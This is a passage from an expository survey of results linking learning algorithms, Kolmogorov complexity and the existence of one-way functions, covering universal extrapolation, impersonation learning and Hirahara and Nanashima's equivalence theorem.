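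To learn f, Carmosino and colleagues treat the generator's output as the table of a new function g on m bits, where g(i) is the ith label. If f has a small circuit, so does g, since a circuit can compute the ith input from i and then apply f. The test therefore rejects every output of the generator and accepts many random tables, which makes it a distinguisher. At this stage the learner has only a tiny advantage over guessing, on the order of 1/L for a generator with L output bits, according to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024). To reach high accuracy, Carmosino and colleagues first encode f in another function, chosen so that predicting it even slightly better than guessing yields an accurate hypothesis for f.

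The learner's running time depends on how strong the lower bound is. The test works on tables with 2^m entries, and m must be large enough for the lower bound to cover the circuit for g, whose size is polynomial in n. If the lower bound holds for circuits of size up to 2^(m^c), then m only has to be a power of log n, and the learner runs in quasi-polynomial time. If the lower bound covers only polynomial-size circuits, m must be a small power of n, and the running time is roughly 2^(n^γ) for some γ between 0 and 1.

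Carmosino and colleagues applied this to constant-depth circuits with AND, OR, NOT and MOD_p gates, which check whether the number of 1s among their inputs is divisible by a fixed prime p. Razborov and Smolensky had given natural proofs of strong lower bounds for these circuits in 1987. From these, Carmosino and colleagues obtained a quasi-polynomial-time learner for uniform inputs with membership queries. Linial, Mansour and Nisan's algorithm cannot handle such circuits in general, because it uses only parities of small sets of bits, and with p = 2 a single gate can compute the parity of all n bits. Nobody had a learner of any kind for this class before 2016, and Goldberg and colleagues report that the 2016 technique is still the only one known.

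Nobody knows whether a learner could succeed using only random examples in less than exponential time. More generally, *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs* (2023) explains that it is unknown whether natural proofs always give learners in Valiant's original PAC model.

### Making slow learners fast

Oliveira and Santhanam (2016), in *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness*, showed that a learner barely faster than brute force can be turned into a much faster one. A brute-force learner can query a 1/polynomial(n) share of all 2^n inputs and store the answers, which gives it a small advantage over random guessing on any function. The paper calls a learner non-trivial if it achieves such an advantage in time 2^n/n^ω(1), which is faster than 2^n by more than any polynomial factor.

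A non-trivial learner can be turned into a test of the kind used in natural proofs. The test takes a function's truth table, runs the learner, answers its queries from the table, and rejects the function if the resulting hypothesis predicts it better than guessing. Functions with small circuits fail the test because the learner succeeds on them. Almost all other functions pass, because the learner only has time to write down a short hypothesis, and there are too few short hypotheses to approximate more than a tiny share of all functions.

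Carmosino and colleagues' method then converts this test back into a learner that is faster than the original. To learn a function of n = 10,000 bits, we can run the slow learner on functions g of only m = 100 bits. Ignoring constants in the exponent, this reduces the running time from about 2^10,000 to about 2^100. But the slow learner must handle functions that are more complex for their input length. A circuit with n³ gates has m⁶ gates when m = √n, so the slow learner must work for circuits of every polynomial size. If it does, polynomial-size circuits are learnable to high accuracy in time 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0.

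The speedup requires uniform inputs, membership queries, and a class at least as powerful as constant-depth circuits with parity gates. Goldberg and colleagues say it is an open question whether anything similar holds for learning from random examples.

Oliveira and Santhanam also derived a dichotomy for typical circuit classes. Either polynomial-size circuits in the class can compute pseudorandom functions secure against subexponential-size circuits, or some algorithm learns every polynomial-size circuit in the class in subexponential time, but not both. Unlike the average-case learners in the main duality, this algorithm must succeed on every target.

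The proof uses a game in which one player picks functions from the class and the other picks tests to tell them from random functions. If the class contains no pseudorandom functions, then for every way of picking functions, some test succeeds. The minimax theorem of game theory then gives a single random mixture of tests that works against every function in the class, and this mixture yields the learner. But the theorem gives no efficient way to find the mixture. The dichotomy therefore holds only in the non-uniform setting, where both the learner and the pseudorandom functions may rely on circuits that no efficient algorithm could construct.

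## Predicting any efficiently generated sequence when one-way functions do not exist

Blum and colleagues showed that if no one-way functions exist, an inverter can find a rule that fits labelled examples. The same idea works for any data that an efficient process generates, labelled or not, even if nobody knows the process.

### Continuing the output of a known program

Suppose a known program turns a random seed into a sequence, and we have seen the beginning of the sequence. To guess the rest, we can find a seed that produces this beginning, run the program on it, and read off what comes next. Finding the seed means inverting the function that maps each seed to the beginning of the program's output. That function is fast to compute, so if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient algorithm inverts it.

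For example, a program might take three bits a, b and c as its seed and output two bits, first "a or b" and then "b and c".

| First bit | Second bit | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 000, 001 |
| 1 | 0 | 010, 100, 101, 110 |
| 1 | 1 | 011, 111 |

If the first bit is 1, there are six possible seeds, all equally likely. Two of them give a second bit of 1, so the right prediction is "1 with probability 1/3". An inverter that always returns 010 is valid, because 010 produces a first bit of 1, but anyone who relied on it would always predict 0. If the inverter always returned 111 instead, they would always predict 1.

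Prediction therefore requires a distributional inverter, which returns a nearly uniform random choice among all the seeds that fit. The usual measure of closeness to uniform is statistical distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. If the inverter's choice is within ε of uniform, the predictions are within ε of the true probabilities, because running the program on the chosen seed cannot increase the distance.

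### From any matching seed to a random one

Impagliazzo and Luby proved in 1989 that if every efficiently computable function has an ordinary inverter, every such function also has a distributional one. Their proof appends a random ℓ-bit hash of the seed to the function's output. We draw the hash function h from a family in which each seed's hash is uniformly random and the hashes of any two different seeds are independent. In the family that Impagliazzo and Levin used, h multiplies the seed by one random element of a finite field with 2^n elements, adds another, and keeps the first ℓ bits.

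Let f be the function to invert and y the observed output. Consider the function

g(x, h) = (f(x), h(x), h).

The function g is also fast to compute, so it has an ordinary inverter. To pick a random preimage of y, we draw a random h and a random ℓ-bit string r, then run the inverter for g on (y, r, h). A correct answer must produce y and hash to r under h.

Suppose y has 1,000 preimages and ℓ = 14, so there are 16,384 possible hashes. About 6% of the time, at least one preimage hashes to r, and in most of those cases only one does. When there is only one, the inverter has a single correct answer, so its output can't be biased toward some preimages, and each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be that answer. We check the inverter's answer by recomputing f and h, and if it is wrong, we try again with a new h and r. This takes about 17 attempts on average.

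The hash can be neither too short nor too long. If its length ℓ were 5, about 31 preimages would share each hash, and the inverter could always return the same one. If ℓ were 40, it would take about a billion attempts to hit the hash of any preimage.

We usually don't know how many preimages there are, but we can estimate the number from the success rate. If y has N preimages and the inverter makes no mistakes, an attempt succeeds with probability at most N/2^ℓ and at least (N/2^ℓ)(1 − N/2^ℓ). We can start with a hash so long that attempts almost never succeed, and shorten it one bit at a time until the success rate passes a small threshold. In the example, the success rate at ℓ = 14 is between 5.7% and 6.1%, so the estimate of N is between about 940 and 1,000. A lower threshold makes the estimate more accurate. Dividing N by the total number of seeds gives the probability that the program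 outputs y.

Real inverters make mistakes, but if one-way functions do not exist, we can reduce the probability of a mistake to any chosen 1/polynomial. This is because any weakly one-way function can be used to build a one-way function.

Cryptographers also use distributional inverters to show that certain protocols need one-way functions. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To show that nothing else is revealed, cryptographers construct a simulator, an efficient program that produces realistic-looking proofs without being given the evidence that the statement is true. In one version, the prover and verifier share a random string, and the prover sends a single message. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues, 2026) explains how Ostrovsky and Wigderson turned the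 simulator into a test of whether a statement is true. The tester draws a genuine shared string, uses a distributional inverter to find coin flips on which the simulator would have output that string, and checks whether the verifier would accept the simulator's proof. The verifier usually accepts if the statement is true and rarely does if it is false. So without one-way functions, problems that are hard on average have no such proofs with small errors.

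Chakraborty and colleagues call the inversion step "universal extrapolation". Hirahara and Nanashima use the term for predicting a sequence without knowing the program that generates it, which requires one idea beyond inversion.

### One distribution that covers every process

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting an unknown process with a mixture of all possible programs. The modern version feeds random bits to a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The machine reads the first bits as a program and uses the rest as that program's random input. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so the mixture gives more weight to simple explanations.

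No algorithm can compute the probabilities in Solomonoff's mixture, because some programs run forever. Impagliazzo and Levin noted that a version with limited memory can be computed in about the same amount of memory but may take exponential time, so they limited the running time instead. The time-bounded universal distribution Q^t is the distribution of the universal machine's output when it runs for t steps on t random bits.

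Suppose a process D has a program of d bits. With probability 2^(−b), where b = O(d), the random bits begin with this program. (The constant in O(d) allows for marking where the program ends.) When they do, the universal machine's output has exactly the distribution D. Therefore, for every string x,

Q^t(x) ≥ 2^(−b) · D(x).

The time limit t must be somewhat longer than the process's own running time, because simulating a program takes longer than running it directly, but a polynomial increase is enough.

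This inequality limits how often predictions based on Q^t can be wrong. Take a process that always prints the same sequence, and suppose b = 50. The process gives this sequence probability 1, so Q^t gives it at least 2^(−50). That probability is the product of the probabilities Q^t gives each bit, given the earlier bits. Whenever Q^t gives the actual next bit a probability of ½ or less, the product falls by at least half. This can happen at most 50 times, even if the sequence has a billion bits.

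For random processes, the standard measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(D ‖ Q) = E[log₂(D(x)/Q(x))], for x drawn from D.

The divergence of Q from D is zero if Q equals D, and grows as Q gives lower probabilities to the strings that D typically produces. Since D(x)/Q^t(x) is at most 2^b, the divergence of Q^t from D is at most b bits.

Now split the sequence into m blocks y₁, …, y_m. Both D and Q^t give the whole sequence a probability that is a product of conditional probabilities, one for each block given the blocks before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which gives the chain rule:

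KL(D ‖ Q^t) = Σᵢ E[KL(D's prediction of yᵢ ‖ Q^t's prediction of yᵢ)],

where both predictions are based on y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁. None of the m terms is negative, and together they come to at most b. The average error per block is therefore at most b/m, or O(d)/m.

For instance, if b = 1,000 and there are two million blocks, the average error is at most 0.0005 bits. At a randomly chosen block, the error exceeds ten times this limit, or 0.005 bits, with probability at most 10%. By Pinsker's inequality, the statistical distance is at most √(KL/2), which is 0.05 for an error of 0.005 bits. So at least 90% of the time, Q^t's probabilities for the next block are within 5 percentage points of the true ones. In general, getting within ε with probability 1 − δ takes a number of blocks proportional to d/(δε²).

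The blocks need not be independent, and the process may change its behaviour over time. But the bound limits only the average error, so the errors may be unevenly spread. A process could print zeros for a million steps and then start doing something complicated, and most of the errors would come after the change.

### Efficient prediction, and strings on which it fails

Predicting with Q^t is thus nearly as good as knowing the process. Q^t also comes from a single known program, the universal machine with its time limit, so the method for known programs applies to it. Given the start of a sequence, a distributional inverter finds a random input on which the universal machine's output begins the same way. The machine then runs on that input to produce the next k bits, which are the prediction. The input consists of a program and its coin flips, so the method in effect picks a random explanation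 of the data, favoring short programs, and predicts what follows from it.

However, the inverter works only on most strings drawn from Q^t, whereas the data come from D. An event with probability p under Q^t can have probability up to 2^b · p under D. If b = 50, even an inverter that fails once in a million times on Q^t might fail on everything D produces. For a fixed process, b is a constant, and a polynomial-time inverter could in principle be accurate enough. But if the process contains a random 1,000-bit key, b is at least 1,000, and an inverter with a failure rate below 2^(−1,000) would take far too long.

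Hirahara and Nanashima solved this problem with a quantity called computational depth. Let K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, be the length of the shortest program that prints x, with no time limit. Let q^t(x) = log₂(1/Q^t(x)). The computational depth of x is

q^t(x) − K(x).

A string x is deep if it has a short description but programs take a long time to produce it. If we pick random programs until one prints x, the chance that this program finishes within t steps is roughly 2^(-d), where d is the depth of x.

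A typical random string of n bits is shallow. Its shortest program essentially contains the string itself, so K(x) and q^t(x) are both about n. The output of a fast pseudorandom generator is also shallow, because for typical seeds K(x) and q^t(x) are close, and both are at most a little more than the seed's length.

To get a deep string, take the alphabetically first n-bit string x whose probability under Q^t is at most 2^(−n). One exists because the 2^n strings of this length have a total probability of at most 1. By definition, q^t(x) is at least n. But a program given only n and t can find x by running the universal machine on all 2^t inputs. K(x) is therefore O(log n + log t), and the depth is close to n or greater.

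An efficient process rarely produces deep strings. Suppose the depth of x is greater than k, so K(x) < q^t(x) − k. The inequality between Q^t and D implies that q^t(x) is at most log₂(1/D(x)) + b. Putting these together gives

D(x) < 2^(b−k) · 2^(−K(x)).

We can sum this over all the deep strings D might output. At most 2^i strings have a shortest program of exactly i bits, so for each i these strings contribute at most 1 to the sum of 2^(−K(x)). The process runs for fewer than t steps, so its outputs are short and i takes at most about t values. The probability of a string with depth above k is therefore at most about t · 2^(b−k). With t = 2^20 and b = 50, a process outputs a string of depth above 100 at most about once in a billion runs.

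Hirahara and Nanashima proved that the extrapolation algorithm fails only on deep strings. Suppose the strings on which it fails have a total probability of just under 2^(−α) under Q^t. A slow program can find all these strings by brute force and multiply each one's probability by nearly 2^α without the total exceeding 1. A string with a higher probability can have a shorter description, so each failure has a description about α bits shorter than q^t(x). The proof makes the failure probability slightly smaller to absorb the lower-order terms, so every failure has a depth greater than α.

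If one-way functions do not exist, a single algorithm extrapolates every string of depth at most α in time polynomial in 2^α, t, k and 1/ε. Efficient processes usually produce strings of logarithmic depth, for which 2^α is polynomial.

The 1,000-bit key no longer prevents efficient prediction. A random key is shallow, because its shortest program and its value of q^t are both about 1,000 bits. It therefore adds almost nothing to the depth of the data and doesn't make the computation exponentially slower. The key does count towards b in the bound on the average error, so it increases the number of blocks needed for accurate predictions.

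### The proposition of 1990

Impagliazzo and Levin stated that one-way functions fail to exist exactly when some efficient algorithm can estimate the probability that the universal machine's output begins with x. The algorithm receives x, the time limit t and an accuracy ε, but not the distribution from which x is drawn. For any distribution that a program can sample in time t, the estimate must be correct to within a factor of 1 + ε with probability 1 − O(ε). The easy half of this equivalence follows because pseudorandom functions would defeat any such algorithm.

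The paper only sketches the other half. It makes inputs for the universal machine by hashing a shorter random string r. If one input in 2^k leads to an output that begins with x, about 2^k inputs should include one that does, so r needs about k bits. The length of the shortest r that works therefore gives an estimate of the probability. Impagliazzo and Levin stated that this length is within 3 bits of the right value for at least two-thirds of the possible hash functions. They compared the method to Occam's razor, since the most likely strings have the shortest r.

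An error of 3 bits is a factor of 8 in probability, which is too much for extrapolation. To predict the next bit, we need the ratio of two probabilities. Suppose outputs begin with x eight times in a million and with x followed by a 1 six times in a million. Then the bit after x is 1 with probability 75%. If both estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2, the calculated probability could be anything from 19% to 300%. With errors of at most 1%, it would be between 73.5% and 76.5%. Predicting many bits requires even better estimates, because the errors add up.

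Hirahara and Nanashima could not find a published proof of the proposition, so they wrote one in 2023. They applied the method of counting preimages with random hashes to the universal machine to get probability estimates within a factor of 1 + ε for any ε. Some recent papers had proved versions that were accurate only to within a constant factor. Hirahara and Nanashima then proved universal extrapolation in two ways. One proof uses the distributional inverter. The other uses ratios of estimated probabilities to predict one bit at a time, and they think Impagliazzo and Levin had this approach in mind.

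### Why input lengths matter

The usual definition of a one-way function requires it to be hard to invert at every sufficiently large input length. If no function meets this definition, every candidate has an inverter that works at infinitely many lengths but might fail at infinitely many others. An extrapolation algorithm built from such an inverter would have the same gaps.

To get an algorithm that works at every large length, Hirahara and Nanashima assume that even "infinitely-often" one-way functions, which need only be hard to invert at infinitely many lengths, do not exist. Goldberg and colleagues explain that this mismatch in lengths is hard to avoid, because people want both cryptography and learning to work at all lengths, but when one fails at some lengths, we get the other only at related lengths.

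Short runs of easy input lengths are harmless. If a function is hard to invert at even lengths and easy at odd ones, we can make it hard at all lengths by ignoring one bit of the input when the length is odd. A problem arises only if the easy and hard lengths come in very long stretches. For example, inversion might be hard for all lengths from n to 2^n, easy from there to 2^(2^n), and so on. Ignoring or adding bits would not help in the middle of an easy stretch, because a secure key would have to be exponentially shorter or longer than the lengths there. Cryptography would then be possible in some ranges and extrapolation in others, which is why Impagliazzo and Levin say that any given level of technology allows exactly one of the two.

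Their proposition also covers running times longer than polynomial. For example, if the hardest function to invert takes quasi-polynomial time on average, universal extrapolation is also possible in quasi-polynomial time.

### Prediction as compression

An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more likely strings. The ideal length for a string with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so q^t(x) is the ideal description length of x under Q^t. Estimating Q^t(x) is equivalent to estimating this length.

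K(x) exceeds q^t(x) by at most O(log t) bits, and for shallow strings q^t(x) is not much greater than K(x). An algorithm that estimates Q^t therefore also estimates K(x) for most strings that an efficient process produces. No algorithm can compute K(x) for all strings, but the exceptions to this estimate are deep strings, which efficient processes hardly ever produce.

Ilango, Ren and Santhanam proved in the early 2020s that one-way functions exist exactly when approximating K(x) is hard on average for some samplable distribution. Hirahara and Nanashima observed that this follows from the 1990 proposition, which also gives a stronger algorithm, since a single algorithm based on Q^t works for all samplable distributions, while Ilango, Ren and Santhanam's depends on the distribution. Hirahara and Nanashima also derived a worst-case version, in which infinitely-often one-way functions exist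 exactly when no efficient algorithm can approximate K(x) on every shallow string x. They describe this problem as somewhat artificial, but no earlier result had characterised one-way functions by the worst-case hardness of any such problem.

*On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (Zimand, 2024) shows that one-way functions exist if and only if compressing a string x to within O(log² n) bits of K(x) is hard on average for some samplable distribution. The proof uses a method, developed earlier by Bauwens and Zimand, that efficiently finds a short program for x given a good estimate of K(x). Running this program decompresses x, but this may be extremely slow because the definition does not limit the program's running time.

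To prove that one-way functions make compression hard, Zimand considers a source that outputs a truly random string half the time and the output of a pseudorandom generator the other half. If the strings have a million bits and the generator's seeds have 100, a near-optimal compressor would shrink the generator's outputs to a tiny fraction of their length but hardly shrink the random strings, so comparing compressed lengths would distinguish the two and break the generator.

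Liu and Pass had found a different equivalence in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*. It applies only to uniformly random strings and concerns K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. K^t(x) depends on a single shortest program, while Q^t(x) adds up the probabilities of all programs that print x in time. The description lengths they give still roughly agree under a standard assumption about removing randomness from algorithms. Most random n-bit strings are almost incompressible, so n is nearly always a close estimate of K^t(x). The hard part is finding the exact value for almost all strings, or identifying the few that are unusually compressible.

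To turn this difficulty into a one-way function, Liu and Pass used a function that takes a number ℓ and a string slightly longer than n bits. It runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps, then outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Anyone who could invert this function could find K^t(z) by using the inverter to look for a program of length 1 that prints z, then length 2, and so on until it succeeded. On random inputs, the function outputs each n-bit string z together with the length of its shortest program at least about 1/n times as often as a uniform draw would produce z. An inverter that fails much less than 1/n of the time on the function's outputs therefore gives the right value of K^t for most random strings.

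In the other direction, an algorithm that computed K^t for every string would break any pseudorandom generator, because the generator's outputs have short, fast programs and random strings do not. But an algorithm that is right for most strings could still be wrong for all the generator's outputs, which normally make up a negligible share of strings of their length. Liu and Pass therefore built a generator that adds only O(log n) bits to its seed and preserves all but O(log n) bits of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm with a low error rate on random strings must be right on many of them.

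A reviewer suggested to Liu and Pass that universal extrapolation might give another proof. They replied that it would at best give a weaker result, because it would have to assume that even approximating K^t is hard, whereas their proof assumes only that computing K^t exactly is hard.

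## From prediction to learning: impersonation, agnostic learning and the equivalence theorem

The extrapolation algorithm continues a sequence realistically. This is enough to solve some learning problems, but for others the learner must do more with the predictions.

### Impersonating someone with a secret

In *Learning to Impersonate* (2006), Naor and Rothblum considered a setting where Alice and Bob share a secret key, which helps Alice recognise Bob. Eve listens to Bob's messages and tries to produce a next message that Alice would accept as Bob's. Bob may flip coins, keep a memory and change his behaviour from round to round, so Eve can't treat his messages as independent samples from one distribution.

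Formally, an efficient program G picks an initial secret state s₀ at random. In each round, a second efficient program D takes the current state and some fresh random bits, and produces a public message and a new secret state. Naor and Rothblum call the pair (G, D) an adaptively changing distribution. Eve sees the messages x₁, x₂, … but never the states or the random bits. After a round i of her choice, she must output a sampler for the next message. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sampler's output distribution must be within statistical distance ε of the true distribution of xᵢ₊₁, given s₀ and the messages so far.

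This standard compares Eve with Alice, who knows the original key but not Bob's later states. A stricter standard would be impossible to meet, because Bob could flip a hundred coins in one round and announce the results in the next. Nobody could predict that announcement from the key and the earlier messages. Eve also can't choose a round in advance, because Bob might send only zeros until then and start using his key in that round.

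Suppose first that Eve has unlimited time and knows G and D. She can list all possible keys and work out how likely each one is, given the messages. If almost all the probability is on keys that lead to nearly the same prediction, she picks one of them and stops. Otherwise, the likely keys lead to different predictions, so seeing the next message will help her tell them apart. Naor and Rothblum proved that her uncertainty about the key, measured as entropy, then falls by at least ε²δ/32 bits on average. Since an s-bit key starts with at most s bits of entropy, this continues for at most about 32s/(ε²δ) rounds on average. If Eve allows 2/δ times as many, which is O(s·ε^−2·δ^−2) rounds, she runs out with probability at most δ/2.

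If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient Eve can sample from the list of 2^s keys, even though she cannot write it out. She applies a distributional inverter to the function that maps the random bits of G and D to Bob's messages, and gets a random key that fits what she has seen. She uses a second inverter to test whether a key's prediction is close to the average prediction.

This test reliably detects a distance of ε/2, but it reliably passes a key only if the distance is below ε²/36. For ε = 0.1, these distances are 0.05 and about 0.0003, so Eve may keep watching when the predictions differ by little more than 0.0003. The drop in entropy is proportional to the square of the distance, so she may gain only on the order of ε⁴δ bits per round, and the bound rises to O(s·ε^−4·δ^−2) rounds. Within that many rounds, an efficient Eve can impersonate any efficient Bob nearly as well as an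 unbounded Eve can.

The second inverter relies on a more general result about distinguishing distributions. Goldreich had shown that one-way functions exist exactly when some pair of samplable distributions is statistically far apart but looks the same to every efficient test. His proof did not settle whether a smaller gap between statistical distance and the advantage of efficient tests is enough, for instance a distance of ½ and a best advantage of 1/100. Naor and Rothblum showed that it is. Suppose a hidden bit decides which of the two distributions produces a sample. Without one-way functions, a distributional inverter can draw random inputs that would have produced the sample, each including a value of the bit. The value that appears more often indicates the more likely source. An observer with unlimited time would also choose the more likely source, so an efficient test can achieve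 an advantage close to the full statistical distance.

If one-way functions exist, Bob can prevent an efficient Eve from impersonating him. He can use his key as the seed of a pseudorandom generator and send the next n bits of its output in each round. If an efficient Eve could imitate his next message, she could distinguish these bits from random ones. For fixed ε and δ, Naor and Rothblum's bound means that an Eve with unlimited time can impersonate Bob in all but O(s) rounds. Bob can resist an efficient Eve for more rounds than this only if one-way functions exist.

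### Impersonation without the code

Naor and Rothblum's Eve knows the programs G and D and uses them to test whether the next message is predictable. Naor and Rothblum thought that any learner would need to do the same. In 2023, Hirahara and Nanashima proved that a learner needs neither the programs nor the test. Their learner picks a round uniformly at random from the first O(s·ε^−2·δ^−1) rounds, observes the messages up to that round, and runs the extrapolation algorithm on them.

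This works because the limit on the extrapolator's total error depends only on the length of the secret and the programs. Bob can choose when to be unpredictable, but he can't be unpredictable very often. He could ruin any particular round that Eve had announced, but a random round is probably a good one. (The full theorem has s + n in place of s, where n is the length of a message. The extra n leaves room for the unknown programs, whose length is fixed and therefore less than n once n is large enough.)

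The table compares the number of rounds for a 1,000-bit secret and ε = δ = 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

| Learner | Rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Naor and Rothblum, unlimited time, known code | s·ε^−2·δ^−2 | 10 million |
| Naor and Rothblum, efficient, known code | s·ε^−4·δ^−2 | 1 billion |
| Hirahara and Nanashima, efficient, unknown code | s·ε^−2·δ^−1 | 1 million |

The efficient learner of 2023 thus has a better bound than the unlimited learner of 2006, despite having less information. The constants are not small. For example, the proof for the efficient 2006 learner has a constant of 829,440.

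Naor and Rothblum also showed that some cases require on the order of 1/δ + s/ε rounds, or about 10,000 in the example, however much computing time the learner has. The 1/δ term is unusual because in PAC learning, raising confidence takes few extra examples: a learner can produce several hypotheses and keep the one that does best on fresh examples. Eve can't do this, because she has only one Bob and he may change before she can check anything. Suppose in each round Bob reveals his key if it is among the first 20% of the keys still possible, and otherwise sends 0. As long as he has sent only zeros, there is a 20% chance that the next message is the key, so Eve cannot be 90% sure of imitating it. With a share of 2δ instead of 20%, this situation is likely to last for about 1/δ rounds.

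Not needing the code matters for Bloom filters, which store a set in less memory than a list of its members would take but sometimes accept an item outside the set, called a false positive. A spam filter might store approved senders this way, and a spammer would then look for an unapproved address that gets through. In *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (2014), Naor and Yogev used the impersonation theorem to show that, if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient attacker who can query the filter will find a false positive whenever the filter saves a non-trivial amount of memory.

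Their attacker had to know the filter's code. If one-way functions do not exist, Hirahara and Nanashima's learner gives a single attack program that works against every such filter, even if its code is hidden, and runs in time polynomial in the time it took to generate that code.

### Why a good prediction can be a bad answer

Extrapolation also solves PAC learning, because the target rule fixes the label of each input, so a realistic label is usually the right one. In agnostic learning, labels can be random even when the input is known, so realistic labels are no longer the best predictions.

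Take a coin that lands 1 two times in three, and suppose the learner sees nothing else. The best rule always answers 1 and is right 2/3 of the time. A perfect extrapolator imitates the coin, so it answers 1 two times in three and 0 otherwise. It is right with probability

(2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9.

This is 11 percentage points worse than the best rule, and more data won't help, since the imitation is already perfect.

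For the coin, the learner can fix this easily by running the extrapolator 100 times on the same data, with fresh random bits each time, and giving the more common answer. The majority will be 1 more than 99.9% of the time.

Hirahara and Nanashima turned this remedy into a general method. In their setting, each round i starts with a string xᵢ, such as an input that needs a label. The learner must predict something about a second string yᵢ before seeing it. For impersonation, xᵢ is empty and yᵢ is Bob's message. They first design a "cheating learner" that can, at any time, request an independent sample of yᵢ from its true distribution given xᵢ and everything that happened before.

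Cheating learners are usually simple. To impersonate Bob, the cheating learner draws one sample and outputs it. For agnostic learning with 0–1 labels, it draws about 1/ε² samples and outputs the majority label. To forecast the three most likely weather outcomes with their probabilities, it draws many samples and counts how often each outcome occurs.

Real learners can't sample the future, but if one-way functions do not exist, they can run the extrapolator instead. Hirahara and Nanashima proved that this works for every efficient cheating learner. If the cheating learner takes q samples and the secret has s bits, O(s·q/(δλ²)) rounds of data are enough to bring the real learner's output within statistical distance λ of the cheating learner's, with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor q appears because KL divergence adds up over independent samples, so if the extrapolator's distribution is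 off by 0.0001 bits for one sample, it is off by 0.01 bits for a batch of 100.

### Reducing the number of examples

This general bound is larger than necessary for agnostic learning. The cheating learner takes 1/ε² samples, and both λ and δ have to be about ε, so the bound is s/ε⁵. With s = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 100 million examples.

The bound is so high because the theorem requires the whole batch of simulated samples to look right, while a majority vote can tolerate larger errors. If the true probability of a 1 is about 67% and the extrapolator's is 60%, a thousand samples would reveal the difference, but the majority is 1 in both cases. If the true probability is 51% and the extrapolator's is 49%, the majority will usually be 0, the less likely label. But 0 is still right 49% of the time, compared with 51% for 1, so the mistake lowers accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

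Choosing the best answer for a slightly wrong distribution reduces the chance of being right, compared with the best answer for the true distribution, by at most twice the statistical distance between the two. Each answer's chance of being right differs between the distributions by at most that distance, and the error can both understate the best answer's chance and overstate the chosen one's. Hirahara and Nanashima's second method uses this fact. With m examples, the average distance is at most about √(s/m), so O(s/ε²) examples bring the loss down to ε. In the example, this is 100,000 instead of 100 million, again ignoring constants. The learner can still draw any number of samples from the extrapolator, because they require computing time but no more data.

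The second method comes from an older theory of prediction without time limits, in which a learner can always find the action with the lowest expected loss. With a time limit, even a learner that knows the probabilities may be unable to find that action. The method therefore applies only to goals that an efficient cheating learner can achieve.

### The agnostic learning theorem

In the resulting theorem, an unknown efficient sampler generates independent labelled examples using an s-bit secret drawn from another unknown samplable distribution. If infinitely-often one-way functions do not exist, an efficient learner finds a hypothesis that is at most ε less accurate than the best possible rule, on average over the secret. For a fixed level of confidence, the learner needs O(s/ε²) examples, which Hirahara and Nanashima showed is optimal up to a constant factor. Conversely, if such a learner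 exists, then infinitely-often one-way functions do not exist.

The learner competes with all functions, including those that no efficient program can compute. It can succeed here because the examples come from an efficient sampler, whereas in the worst case the labels could follow a function that no efficient program can even approximate. A sampler could, for instance, pick a random string y, compute x = f(y) for some function f that is fast to compute, and label x with y. The best rule then has to invert f, and if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient algorithm can do this for most x.

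This example does not fit the average-case PAC theorem of Blum and colleagues, because its labels are longer than one bit and the sampler chooses the label before the input. Their theorem assumes that some rule fits the labels perfectly and that the sampler picks the inputs independently of the rule. Hirahara and Nanashima's theorem drops all these restrictions.

Allowing inputs to depend on the rule required a different kind of learner. The 1993 learner is proper, and finding a rule of the form "A or B" that fits the examples is NP-hard. If inputs may depend on the rule, someone can encode a random instance of an NP problem in the examples, so that any rule of this form that fits them reveals a solution. A proper learner would then solve NP problems on average. Nobody knows how to prove that this is possible whenever one-way functions don't exist, and a proof would rule out Pessiland, the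 hypothetical world with hard problems but no cryptography.

Hirahara and Nanashima's learner is improper. Its hypothesis contains the training examples and runs the extrapolator on them for each new input. The hypothesis is therefore about n·s/ε² bits long for n-bit inputs. With n = 100 and the numbers used before, that is about 10 million bits, compared with 1,000 for the secret.

The theorem covers noisy labels only if an efficient process generates the noise. Klivans, Lee and Wan had studied a version of the problem in which the target comes from a samplable distribution, but an adversary may then corrupt a share of its labels in any pattern. Hirahara and Nanashima's learner does not work in that version, because the pattern may be one that no efficient process can produce.

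### Five equivalent statements

Hirahara and Nanashima combined these results into a theorem which says that the following statements are all true or all false.

1. Infinitely-often one-way functions do not exist.
2. An efficient algorithm learns every unknown adaptively changing distribution, on average over the initial secret.
3. An efficient algorithm learns distributions. From independent samples, it builds a sampler with nearly the same distribution as the source, for most sources drawn from any unknown samplable distribution.
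4. An efficient algorithm learns all functions agnostically on average, under the conditions of the agnostic learning theorem.
5. For each samplable distribution over small circuits, an efficient algorithm with membership queries predicts the circuit's labels on uniform inputs slightly better than chance.

Statement 1 implies statements 2 and 4 by extrapolation. Statement 3 is the special case of statement 2 in which Bob's state never changes. Statement 4 implies statement 5, since a learner need not use its queries. Statement 5 implies statement 1, because if statement 1 were false, pseudorandom functions would defeat the learner.

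Statement 3 also implies statement 1. Suppose each sample consists of a random input followed by the n-bit value of a pseudorandom function at that input. A learner would have to produce a small circuit that generates such pairs. If the function were truly random, no small circuit could do this even approximately, because the function has too many independent values. The learner's success would therefore show that the function was not random.

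The equivalence is surprising because some of these statements look much weaker than others. An algorithm for statement 5 can choose its own inputs and faces no noise. It may be designed for one distribution over circuits, and it can be wrong 49% of the time. An algorithm for statement 4 gets random, possibly noisy examples from an unknown source and must come close to the best possible accuracy. Yet if the first kind of algorithm exists for every samplable distribution over circuits, then the second kind exists too.

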